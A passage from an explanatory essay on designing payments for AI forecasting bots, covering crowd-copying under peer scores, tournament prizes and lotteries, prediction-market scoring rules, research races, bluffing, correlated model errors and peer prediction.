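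Whether following the analysts did any harm is less clear. GPT-5's ratings matched the shares' later performance 33.0% of the time when it had the analyst's rating and 33.6% when it didn't. The analysts' own ratings matched 33.1% of the time, and always answering "neutral" would have scored 40%, so there was very little skill in this test that herding could have reduced.

The opposing evidence comes from a Federal Reserve paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), in which Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic laboratory herding experiments with language models as the traders. Each trader receives a private clue and sees what others have done. The models relied mainly on their private clues, and did so more than human players. When instructed to maximise profit, however, they followed others where it was profitable.

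The two results are compatible, because a model may stick to simple evidence and still adopt a stated conclusion when the evidence is long and ambiguous. In the laboratory games, each model gets a clear clue of its own. In *Fin-Bias*, the model forms a view from about 4,000 tokens of someone else's analysis, which already states a conclusion. A forecasting bot that reads news stories quoting the odds seems closer to the *Fin-Bias* case, and GPT-4.5's near-exact copying of prices on ForecastBench is consistent with this.

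*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports that agents choosing between two meaningless options came to agree even though they weren't rewarded for it. Neither option was right, so agreeing couldn't make the agents less accurate, and we can infer little from the result about agents that hold evidence.

An organiser could test whether a particular bot follows the crowd by adapting the false-rating test and rerunning the bot with a wrong crowd forecast in its prompt. The bot's own explanation of its forecast is a poor substitute. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI trading systems, ranks a system's own account of its decisions below every other kind of evidence about them. It also lists reruns on identical inputs as the evidence that studies record least often.

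None of these experiments measured whether models do less research when they can see a consensus. But the table of clue values gives the operator a reason to cut research whether or not the model copies the consensus.

### Why peer scores reward copying

Metaculus ranks entrants by peer score, which compares each forecast with everyone else's on the same question:

peer score = 100 × (log of own probability − average log of the others' probabilities)

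Here "probability" means the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Scores on each question add up to zero. The subtraction leaves the rule proper for a forecaster paid by the point, as subtracting the consensus's score does.

Copying the crowd still earns a good peer score. Metaculus calculated an average peer score of 12.9 for its own crowd forecast in its analysis of a mid-2025 tournament, and 14.8 in its spring 2026 analysis. The crowd forecast would have ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

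Copying the crowd forecast scores well because the score subtracts the average of the other entrants' scores, and the crowd forecast is better than the average entrant. Suppose three entrants report 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, and a fourth copies their average of 0.40. The copier gains either way, scoring +9.6 if the event happens and +3.9 if it doesn't. Sempere and Lawsen likewise prove that, with squared errors, repeating the average forecast never scores worse than leaving the question blank. They also judged that a newcomer who entered the Metaculus median "with no thought" could reach the top 100 within a few months, and they found a forecaster in the top ten who had been less accurate per question than the crowd. Both observations date from 2021, and Metaculus has changed its scoring since.

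Ranking bots by total score makes copying more attractive. FutureEval does this so that no bot wins by getting lucky on a few questions. In spring, one bot had an average good enough for the top five but came 41st because it answered only 51 questions. A copier can answer all 297, and at 14.8 points a question it would earn about 4,400 points, more than the 4,162 earned by the bot in fifth place. The comparison is loose because the 14.8 was earned against the site's human users, but it shows why the bots must not see a good crowd forecast.

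Ranking by average score has the opposite fault. Sempere and Lawsen point out that entrants then do better by skipping questions on which they can gain little. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and an entrant knows it won't happen, a forecast of 0% improves on the crowd's squared error by only 0.0025. Submitting that forecast lowers the entrant's average if they usually gain more.

The organiser can avoid both faults by subtracting the crowd forecast's score, instead of the entrants' average, from each entrant's score on every question and then adding up the results. A copier then gets exactly zero on every question, and small improvements still raise the total. The change would also show which entrants had beaten copying, as the copier line does for ForecastBench.

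Under a peer score, an entrant can open extra accounts, have them forecast badly and profit from the lower average. Sempere and Lawsen raised this problem for human forecasters, and the trick is easier for someone who already runs a bot. To prevent it, the organiser should subtract the score of a forecast that entrants can't influence, such as the hidden Pro median or a market price recorded at the deadline.

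### What hidden forecasts have revealed about bots

Metaculus compares two teams with a head-to-head score, which is 100 times the log of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. It picks the bot team by taking the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions the Pros did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions does not decide who makes the team. For yes/no questions, the team forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

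| Tournament | Top-ten bot team against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20.0 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.25%. The 95% interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, and Wilson reports that the further improvement in summer was not statistically significant (p = 0.784).

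Individual bots still trail the Pros. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. In spring the Pro team scored higher on 64% of the questions, but many of its losses were larger than its wins.

The bots can't have reached this level by copying the Pros. Some may have used market prices they found elsewhere, but the results can't show how much they relied on them.

A larger team did much worse. In summer, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, which means it put 11% less probability on the actual outcome than they did. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Adding more bots beyond ten made the forecast worse until the team reached about 50. A plain median counts weak and strong bots equally, so an organiser that pays for entries shouldn't expect a better forecast just because more bots enter.

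### Prizes for the top places

Hidden forecasts and a better benchmark deal with copying, but the prizes can then push entrants too far from the consensus. Suppose 99 entrants all submit the consensus of 0.40 on a single question, with one prize for the best score. A hundredth entrant that copies them has a 1% chance of winning the tie-break. If it instead submits 0.39, without doing any research or believing that forecast, it beats everyone whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 60% of the time.

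Better-informed entrants face the same temptation. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) describe two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this two-person contest in 2007 and found that forecasters who care about rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Ottaviani and Sørensen similarly showed in 2006 that winner-take-all contests make professional forecasters' predictions differ too much from one another.

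People do play this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. He modelled the games, then modelled what his rivals were likely to submit, and chose the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Modelling his rivals did not make his forecasts more accurate.

More questions make gambling less rewarding. In the earlier example, the researcher's belief moves from 0.40 to 0.70 or 0.25. If it competes against 50 rivals that do no research and shift every forecast ten percentage points up or down at random, at least one of them will beat it in more than half of tournaments with ten unrelated questions. With 100 questions, that happens in about one tournament in twenty.

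Dividing the prizes more evenly also helps. If the organiser splits a large pool in proportion to total score, a guaranteed 1,000 points earns the same on average as an even chance of 2,000 or nothing. If the organiser splits it in proportion to the square of the score, the gamble earns twice as much.

Exaggeration can help the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and co-authors in which the average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. Honest forecasts all include the same public information, so a simple average gives it too much weight, and exaggeration partly corrects for this. But the organiser can make that correction itself when it combines the forecasts, and can do so more reliably if it knows they are honest.

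Competition also discourages entrants from sharing what they find. Sempere and Lawsen checked the ten leading Metaculus forecasters and found that eight had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. An organiser that wants reasons as well as forecasts has to require the reasons or pay for them separately.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Their solution is to use a lottery. Each of n entrants gets a score between 0 and 1 from a strictly proper rule, and its chance of winning the prize is

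1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

The construction resembles the peer score, except that entrants earn chances of winning instead of points. An entrant that wants the prize should maximise its expected score, which it does by forecasting honestly. Attitudes to risk don't matter, because every entrant prefers a higher chance of winning.

The lottery gives only a weak incentive for research. With ten entrants and the quadratic score, research raises a forecaster's score by 0.045 and their chance of winning by 0.45 percentage points. The prize must be at least $311 for that extra chance to be worth $1.40. The organiser can cut the necessary prize to $103 by instead using the V-shaped rule with a 25% quadratic share in the lottery, which mainly rewards being on the right side of the consensus.

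The best of n forecasters will also usually lose, since nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. For tournaments with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose running a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The table shows how often the researcher would beat a single copier if both report honestly.

| Questions | Highest total quadratic score | Lotteries using the quadratic score | Lotteries using the V-shaped mixture |
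|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 60% | 77% |
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 92% |
| 300 | Nearly 100% | 78% | 99% |

Over 300 questions, lotteries with the right scoring rule identify the researcher almost as reliably as a plain ranking does, and they keep the reports honest. With 30 questions, they are much less reliable than the ranking. The honesty result also holds only if entrants regard the questions as unrelated. The method can't use the log score, because that score has no lower limit, so Metaculus would have to change how it measures accuracy to adopt it.

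### Paying for what a report adds

Rankings reward entrants for beating each other, but the payer usually wants one good combined forecast. The payer can instead pay each entrant the difference between the combined forecast's score with and without that entrant's report. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Wang, 2026) recommends this approach for groups of AI models.

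Part of Wang's case is unconvincing. Wang argues that under the Brier score, models with correlated beliefs do best by understating the probability of uncommon events. In Wang's simulation of five models, the combined forecast then misses 7.25 times as many of these events. But the proof assumes both that each model's belief is calibrated and that the true chance equals the average of all the beliefs. Both assumptions can hold only if all the models have the same belief, in which case none has any reason to misreport it.

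Calibrated forecasts can still combine badly for the simpler reason that their average can understate the combined evidence. If two entrants start from 0.50 and each finds an independent clue that justifies 0.70, both honestly report 0.70 and the average is 0.70, but the two clues together support 0.84.

Plain averaging also means that paying for contribution can reward dishonesty, contrary to Wang's claim that such payments always make honesty the best policy. If the only other report is 0.40, an entrant that believes 0.70 must report 1.00 to bring the average to 0.70.

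The payer can avoid rewarding copies by treating each report as evidence. It starts from the consensus odds and multiplies them by the ratio of each report's odds to the consensus odds. If the consensus is 0.40, a copied report of 0.40 multiplies the odds by one, so it changes nothing and earns nothing. A lone researcher that reports 0.70 moves the combined forecast to 0.70, so it has no reason to exaggerate. With several researchers, each still does best by reporting honestly, as long as the others do too and their findings are independent.

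Wang tested contribution-based weights on data about network attacks and card fraud, using five conventional machine-learning models that each saw 60% of the variables. The weights worked better than majority voting or a trained combiner with 500 or fewer labelled examples. The models did no research, so the test supports the method as a way of combining forecasts but does not show how it affects effort.

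Overlapping findings are the main difficulty. If two researchers discover the same court filing and the payer recognises the duplication, removing either report leaves the combined forecast unchanged, so neither researcher earns anything. This is partly what the payer wants, since it gains nothing from the second discovery, but an operator that expects rivals to find the filing may not look for it. The payer could split the value of the discovery equally between the researchers, but then an entrant that could see a researcher's forecast before the deadline would collect half the payment for copying it. A payer that rewards contributions therefore still has to keep forecasts hidden until the deadline.

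## Using prediction markets when forecasters can wait for others

Unlike a tournament with hidden forecasts, a prediction market shows everyone the latest forecast and pays nothing for repeating it, so operators can't profit by waiting to copy someone else's research. However, they may race each other to find the same fact, skip the research because they expect someone else to find it first, or withhold what they know until it is worth more.

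### Paying for the change in the price

The economist Robin Hanson designed a market that works even with only one trader. An ordinary betting market needs someone to take the other side of each bet. In Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, the payer instead runs a program that always offers to trade, so the market works like a scoring rule when there are few traders and like a normal market when there are many.

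Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets out the rule. The payer chooses an opening price, and any trader can replace the current price with a new one. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of its new price minus the score of the price it replaced. With the log score, a trader that moves the price from p to x receives

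b × ln(x / p) if the event happens,
b × ln((1 − x) / (1 − p)) if it does not.

The payer also chooses b, the liquidity setting, which determines how much money is at stake for a given change in price. In the running example, the price opens at 0.40, and research leads to a belief of 0.70 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. With b at $20, the payments are as follows.

| New price | If the event happens | If it does not | Expected by a trader who believes the new price |
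|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (no change) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.70 | +$11.19 | −$13.86 | $3.68 |
| 0.25 | −$9.40 | +$4.46 | $1.00 |

The first researcher therefore expects $1.89 on average, or 0.0945b. To cover $1.40 of research, b must exceed about $14.80.

Traders usually see this as buying and selling contracts, and *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) shows that the two descriptions are equivalent. To move the price from 0.40 to 0.70, a trader spends $13.86 on about 25 contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens. The first costs 40 cents and the last 70 cents. If the event doesn't happen, the trader loses the whole $13.86, so the rule suits operators that can put money at risk.

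The payer's bill doesn't depend on the number of traders. If one trader moves the price from 0.40 to 0.55 and another moves it to 0.70, together they receive what a single trader would have received for the whole move. The payer owes the most, b × ln(1/0.40) or 0.916b, if the event happens and the price has reached 1. With b at $20, that is $18.33. If the price always ended at the correct answer, the average bill would be 0.673b, or $13.46.

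Hanson advises the payer to open the market at the payer's own best estimate. If the starting price is out of date, the first trader can earn a reward by copying a newer estimate, as with the V-shaped rule.

### Racing for the same fact

Suppose two AI systems could each spend $1.40 to find the same fact, and neither knows whether the other is looking. The first to trade collects the $1.89. By the time the other tries to trade, the price already reflects the fact, so it loses the $1.40 it spent. A system that does no research breaks even and can read the improved price for free.

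If both always did the research, each would win the race half the time and expect 94 cents, which doesn't cover the cost. If neither did, either could make a profit by starting. Two identical systems therefore settle on doing the research with some probability q, chosen so that research just breaks even:

$1.89 × (1 − q/2) = $1.40.

This gives q of about 0.52. The probability that neither system does the research is (1 − 0.52)², so about 23% of questions get no research, even though it would have been profitable for a single system on every one. On another 27%, both systems pay to find the same fact.

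More competitors widen the gap. With ten such systems, each does the research only about 7% of the time, and 49% of questions go unresearched.

If the market stays open, the gap may only delay the research. When the price hasn't changed after the first day, both systems can infer that nobody has done the research, and they face the same choice again. After three such rounds, only about 1% of questions would remain unresearched. The 23% gap therefore matters most for questions with a short deadline.

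If the payer raised b to $29.60, both systems would always do the research, but the payer would be paying twice for the same fact. Giving one system an exclusive first turn would be better. With b at $15, that system's expected payment is $1.42, which is almost exactly what the research costs and is enough for the system to do it every time.

*Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) studies the waste this kind of race causes. Its examples include people paid to attend tennis matches and send results to bettors a few seconds before the broadcast. In one of its models, competing traders spend the entire value of the information on trying to get it first. Similarly, the two AI systems above spend an average of $1.45 a question, which is all the market pays them.

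Schoenebeck and colleagues propose two other designs. For a decision with a fixed deadline, the payer collects all reports in one batch and gives every honest reporter the same expected reward, which removes the advantage of speed. When information loses value over time, the payer rewards each report by how much it adds to that value, so traders hurry only as much as the payer needs.

### Why the price can't contain everything

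*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why costly research and fully informative prices can't coexist. In its model, traders can either pay to learn part of an asset's future return or just watch the price. If the price revealed everything the researchers knew, the watchers would do just as well without paying, so nobody would pay. But then the price would reflect no research and someone could profit by doing some, so neither situation can last.

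In their model, random changes in the supply of the asset blur the price. Watchers can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage, so researchers keep some of their advantage. Traders switch between researching and watching until both do equally well. At that point, the share of the discoverable variation that the price fails to reflect is

(e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where c is the cost of research, a measures how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is the discoverable part of the return's variance divided by the undiscoverable part. If the two parts are equal and ac is 0.05, the price misses about 11% of what research could reveal. If the cost doubles, it misses 22%.

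The formula doesn't include the amount of noise, because more noise makes research more profitable, which attracts researchers until the price is as informative as before. With no noise, the model has no equilibrium.

The same difficulty arises in a prediction market with no subsidy. To earn back $1.40, the researcher in the example has to buy or sell seven contracts at 40 cents, and somebody has to take the other side. A cautious trader would refuse, wondering why anyone wants to trade at that price.

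The researcher's profit can come from a subsidy or from noise traders. Hanson proposes a subsidy, in which the payer's program knowingly trades with better-informed people and absorbs the loss. Markets with real money at stake can also rely on noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to information. Economists have hypothesised that such traders exist (Dow and Gorton, 2006, *Noise Traders*), and people who bet on their own football team are an example. But a payer can't count on many people having strong feelings about Airbus deliveries, so narrow questions will usually need a subsidy.

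The remaining answer is a private advantage, such as a cheaper research system or a dataset nobody else has. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper on detecting informed trading, applies Grossman and Stiglitz to prediction markets and concludes that informed traders earn returns in proportion to their advantage. An advantage also prevents the race described above, because a system will look for a fact if it expects no rival to find it. But the largest advantages may belong to insiders, who have done no research and may be breaking a duty by trading.

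### Waiting and bluffing

A trader that already has a fact may still earn more by waiting to trade on it. Suppose an event happens only if two independent conditions both hold, each with a 50% chance. One system has checked the first condition and another has checked the second. The price opens at 0.25. With b at $20, the first system to trade expects to earn $4.32 and the second expects to earn $6.93. Both would rather trade second, because the second trader can combine its own fact with what the first trade revealed.

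A trader can also bluff. Suppose it believes the probability is 0.70 when the price is 0.40, and it first pushes the price down to 0.30. That trade loses $3.10 on average. If others treat that trade as evidence against the event and push the price to 0.20, the trader can then buy up to 0.70 and expect $11.65, for a total of $8.55, compared with $3.68 from trading honestly. If nobody reacts, it can still buy up to 0.70 and expect the same $3.68, because the two trades add up to the honest one. The bluff costs it money only if someone else raises the price before it buys.

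In 2010, Yiling Chen and co-authors worked out when traders under the log rule have reason to wait or bluff. If the traders' clues are independent once the outcome is known, like separate noisy readings of the same thing, trading honestly at the first opportunity is the equilibrium. That no longer holds if the clues are independent of each other and jointly determine the outcome, as in the two-condition example. They suggested shrinking the payments for later trades, which makes waiting and bluffing less profitable.

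The scoring rule also affects whether traders wait. Schoenebeck and colleagues describe a market that uses the quadratic score for an event with a 2% chance, where each trader has a clue that is right 80% of the time. If K is $100, the first clue is worth only 8 cents, the second 21 cents and the third 31 cents, because one clue barely moves such a low probability. A trader that expects to be first will therefore wait. Under the log rule, the first of these clues is worth the most, so traders no longer have this reason to wait.

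An AI operator could automate either tactic. A payer that suspects waiting or bluffing can collect sealed reports instead.

### When prices gather what traders know

Despite these tactics, the price may eventually reflect everything the traders know. Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that the price of a "separable" contract converges to the truth in every equilibrium if traders are rational, together know the answer and can keep trading indefinitely. A contract is separable if traders can never all agree on its expected value while its actual value is still uncertain.

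Some simple contracts fail this test. Suppose two traders each see a different coin flip, and the contract pays if the flips match. Each trader still thinks the probability of a match is 0.50, so neither trades, and the price stays at 0.50. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know whether the contract pays.

Ostrovsky's result concerns facts that traders already have. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, let traders buy further information before each trade. They find that when research is cheap enough, the price converges to the truth for any contract that pays a different amount in every possible state of the world, whoever is trading and whatever they know at the start. A small fall in the cost of research can make the price converge in a market where it otherwise would not.

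Most yes/no contracts lack this guarantee. They pay only two amounts, and Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that markets for some contracts that pay the same in several states can get stuck however cheap research becomes. These include any yes/no contract on an event that can happen in at least two ways and fail to happen in at least two ways, which covers most yes/no questions. Many of these markets will still work, but cheaper AI research doesn't guarantee it.

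### What people buy in the laboratory

People in laboratory markets often buy too much research, although the free-riding argument predicts that they will do too little. Galanis and Mikhalishchev cite several studies with this finding, including a 2017 study by Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth.

Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2018), in *Information (non)aggregation in markets with costly signal acquisition*, ran six versions of a laboratory market that differed in how much traders paid for clues about an asset's value. When clues were costly, prices did not combine the information in them. Traders who bought clues earned more from trading than those who didn't, but not enough to cover what they had paid for the clues.

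Page and Siemroth later pooled data from 664 experimental markets in five studies. In their 2021 paper, they reported that prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. In the running example, the price would stop somewhere below 0.55 when the research supports 0.70. At a price of 0.55 with b at $20, a second trader with the same fact would still expect to earn 94 cents.

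These results probably don't apply directly to AI operators. A student in an experiment may buy a clue out of curiosity and lose a little money. An operator that answers hundreds of questions will notice that its research doesn't pay and cut it, so its behaviour should be closer to what the theory predicts.

### Markets of language models

A market can combine language models' information only if the models interpret other traders' moves. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this in 1,772 small markets under the log rule. In each market, three models took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds. Each model received private clues about three yes/no facts, and their combined clues were always enough to determine the answer.

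In the easiest version, the contract pays if at least two of the three facts are true, and each model knows one fact. A model whose fact is true should move the price to 0.75. The next model can infer from the price that this fact is true, and if its own fact is also true, it should move the price to 1. In the hardest version, the contract pays if exactly two facts are true, and each model knows the two facts assigned to the others. The models must then draw conclusions from earlier traders leaving the price at 0.50.

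| Version | Probability the median market gave the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Easy | Almost 1 |
| Medium | Almost 1 |
| Hard | 0.73 |
| Very hard | 0.50 |

Some markets ended with prices that put almost all the probability on the wrong answer. This happened in as few as 1.4% of markets in the easy version but more than 19% in the very hard one. It happened less often with more capable models. Letting the models post public comments, adding rounds, and telling the models to plan ahead made no detectable difference.

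In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These markets did better than the earlier ones on the three easier versions but not on the hardest, where final prices tended to be near 0.50 instead of close to the wrong answer. That is still an improvement for a payer, who loses less by acting on an uninformative price than on a wrong one.

The experiment also shows that timing can matter a lot. If every model had traded perfectly, the first to trade would have earned £9 on average, the second £14 and the third £52. Galanis fixed the order, so no model could wait for the best position, but an operator in an open market could wait. He also gave the models their clues for free, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have paid for research.

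### How many forecasters ten models are worth

Ten AI traders may all make the same mistake even if none of them copies the others. Suppose each of n forecasters has errors of the same typical size and any two have an error correlation of r. Averaging their forecasts reduces the squared error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters would. For ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.6, this gives 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

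| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The effective number of forecasters can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between models, so at a correlation of 0.6 even a million models would count as fewer than two independent ones. Paying $1.40 for each of ten such models costs about $9 per effective forecaster.

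Several studies find correlations this high. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people.

That figure overstates how far the models share mistakes, because Spiro measured errors against what happened, and every forecaster faces the same luck. If two forecasters each missed the true chance by about ten points, independently, on questions where that chance is 20% or 80%, their errors against the outcomes would still have a correlation of about 0.94. But luck can't account for all of Spiro's result. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions and the models averaged about 0.175, so at least half of the models' error was avoidable. The correlation is too high for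 those avoidable errors to have been independent. The models couldn't search the web, so they may all have lacked the same news.

Questions with known answers avoid the problem of luck. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated numerical quantities. Repeated estimates by the same model varied independently around that model's average for the question, but the averages of different models were wrong in the same direction. These errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme values. Switching models therefore leaves much of the error in place.

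In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran a market in which ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, traded on questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent traders. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%), and increasing the number of copies to 40 didn't help.

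Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. In one family of 8-billion-parameter models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Using models from different families lowered it to 0.40. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered it nearly as much, to 0.44, and needs only one model. The study used small models and questions designed to mislead, so the exact figures may not apply to systems that research current events.

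Better models don't seem to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, as do models from the same developer. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compares the trading decisions of seven models in 64 scenarios. It also finds that similarity increases with capability, but that sharing a developer makes no significant difference.

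Ross and colleagues then put the models into simulated markets with traders who bought and sold at random. As models replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. But when every model read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, adding models made the price less accurate. In markets with only models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measures how well models follow instructions. Even so, a widely read but mistaken news story could affect many AI forecasters at once.

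Correlated traders can also push a price too far if they mistake each other's trades for new evidence. Suppose three systems find the same filing, which justifies moving the price from 0.40 to 0.70, and the first system makes that trade. If the second assumes that the first had different information, it adds the filing's evidence again and moves the price to 0.89. The third makes the same mistake and moves it to 0.97. With b at $20, the second system loses $2.69 on average from its mistake. A more careful trader can profit by moving the price back, but there may be no such trader if all of them are built on similar models.

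### Choosing between a market and separate payments

A market is most useful when the payer doesn't know who has the relevant information. If the payer offers ten systems separate bets at the consensus odds and they all find the same filing, it pays ten times for one discovery, for a total of $14 if each bet just covers the research. A market with b at $20 pays $1.89 for the discovery, to whichever system trades on it first. If the systems find different things, the market rewards each for the price movement it causes, and the payer's maximum loss stays the same.

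Markets also suit questions that stay open for months, because they pay for each update as news arrives. The payer doesn't have to decide when to ask again or whom to ask.

Separate payments work better when only a few operators could do the research and they would all find the same thing. The payer can hire one of them to avoid the race and avoid leaving 23% of questions unresearched. Separate payments also work better when the answer depends on combining different facts, since the payer can collect the evidence itself instead of hoping that traders will infer it from the price. Operators that can't afford to lose money need separate payments too. A market also has to settle bets against something, so if a question's outcome may never be known, the market needs a substitute for it.

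The best-known direct comparison of prediction markets with separately collected forecasts, by Pavel Atanasov and co-authors in 2017, covered 261 forecasts of political and economic events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the separate forecasts, as *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* notes. But Atanasov and co-authors also found that separate forecasts made by teams beat the market when the organisers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for excessive caution. A payer that can weight and correct forecasts this way needs a market less.

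The payer can also combine the two methods by buying sealed forecasts from a few operators that use different models and sources, then opening a subsidised market with the aggregate forecast as its starting price. Early researchers get paid without having to race, and the market pays later traders only for what they add.

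## Paying for forecasts whose outcome comes late or never

Every payment described so far depends on an outcome. If the outcome comes late, the payer can wait for it and pay then. In the running example, an operator that discounts future money at 10% a year will do $1.40 of research for a payment ten years away only if the maximum payment K under the V-shaped rule rises from $8.40 to about $22. Many operators won't wait that long, or won't trust the payer to still be around. Other questions are never resolved. Nobody will observe how many people would have died without a particular vaccination campaign, and a conditional question has no outcome if its condition is never met.

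The usual substitute for the outcome is peer prediction, which pays for each report according to how it relates to other reports on the same question. It assumes that forecasters who research a question separately will tend to agree because the truth influences their answers in the same direction. But forecasters can also agree for other reasons.

### Comparing one report with another

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) introduced the method for product reviews in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, but they also had in mind outcomes that come too late to motivate anyone now. In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A reviewer has a good experience with a high-quality product 85% of the time and with a low-quality one 45% of the time. A reviewer who has a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next reviewer will have a good one, so if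 she were paid simply for agreeing with the next reviewer, she would do better to falsely report a good experience.

Miller and colleagues therefore treat each report as a prediction of the next one. The payer's program uses the report to calculate the probability that the next reviewer will report "good", then scores that probability with a proper scoring rule. The probability is 54% after a report of "bad" and 71% after a report of "good". Under the log score, a reviewer with a bad experience expects −0.69 if she reports it and −0.75 if she lies, so she does better by being honest as long as the next reviewer is honest too.

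The same payments can motivate reviewers to make an effort, but this is expensive. A reviewer who never tries the product does best by always reporting "good", which earns −0.656 on average. One who tries it and reports honestly earns −0.632 on average. The difference is small because one person's experience reveals little about another's, so the payer would have to multiply these scores by $58 to cover $1.40 of effort.

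The method also requires the payer to know all these probabilities in advance. Honest reporting isn't its only stable result, either. If everyone reports "good" without trying anything, each reviewer scores −0.34, which is much better than the honest score, and no reviewer gains by switching alone.

### Using many questions to detect empty agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, deal with both problems when the payer has many similar yes/no questions. To pay a forecaster for one answer, the simplest version of their method works as follows:

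1. Find another forecaster who answered the same question, and award one point if the two agree.
2. Take one other question that only the first forecaster answered and one that only the second answered. Subtract a point if those two answers match.

The second step estimates how often the pair would agree by chance. Suppose half the true answers are yes, and a careful researcher is right 89% of the time. Two such researchers agree 80% of the time if their mistakes are independent.

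| What both forecasters do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and report honestly | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Always answer yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Research is better than tossing a coin once each point is worth more than $4.67. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that when points are worth enough, everyone working hard and reporting honestly is a stable arrangement, and that no other stable arrangement pays more.

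The proof assumes that forecasters' mistakes are independent once the true answer is known, and that the questions are similar enough that forecasters' answers to one reveal their habits on another. It also assumes that a forecaster who does no work can only guess at random, so that nothing except the truth connects one forecaster's answers to another's. That last assumption is the hardest to defend for AI systems that can all read the same web page.

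Forecasters also usually have a probability in mind, even if the payer asks for yes or no. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows how this can lead them all to give the same answer. In its example, each forecaster sees a number that combines a shared component with private noise and averages zero. The payer asks for "high" if the number is above 0.1 and "low" otherwise, and simply rewards forecasters for agreeing with a peer. A forecaster who sees 0.11 thinks there is only a 48% chance that a peer's number is above 0.1, so it reports "low". Others just above 0.1 do the same, which raises the effective cut-off and gives forecasters with slightly higher numbers a reason to switch, until everyone reports "low".

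The Dasgupta and Ghosh payment can prevent that collapse. But Frongillo and colleagues find that it often leaves just one workable cut-off, which depends on the forecasters' information, not the payer's choice. A payer who asks whether a risk exceeds 10% may get answers that look honest but are about a different cut-off.

### When a cheap signal pays better than research

Suppose all the forecasters can read the same market price for free, and each answers yes whenever the price is above 0.50, which happens on half the questions. They agree on every shared question and on half of the others, so they earn 0.50 points each, while careful researchers earn 0.30 points. Raising W only widens the gap. At $10 a point, copiers earn $5 a question and researchers earn $3, or $1.60 after costs.

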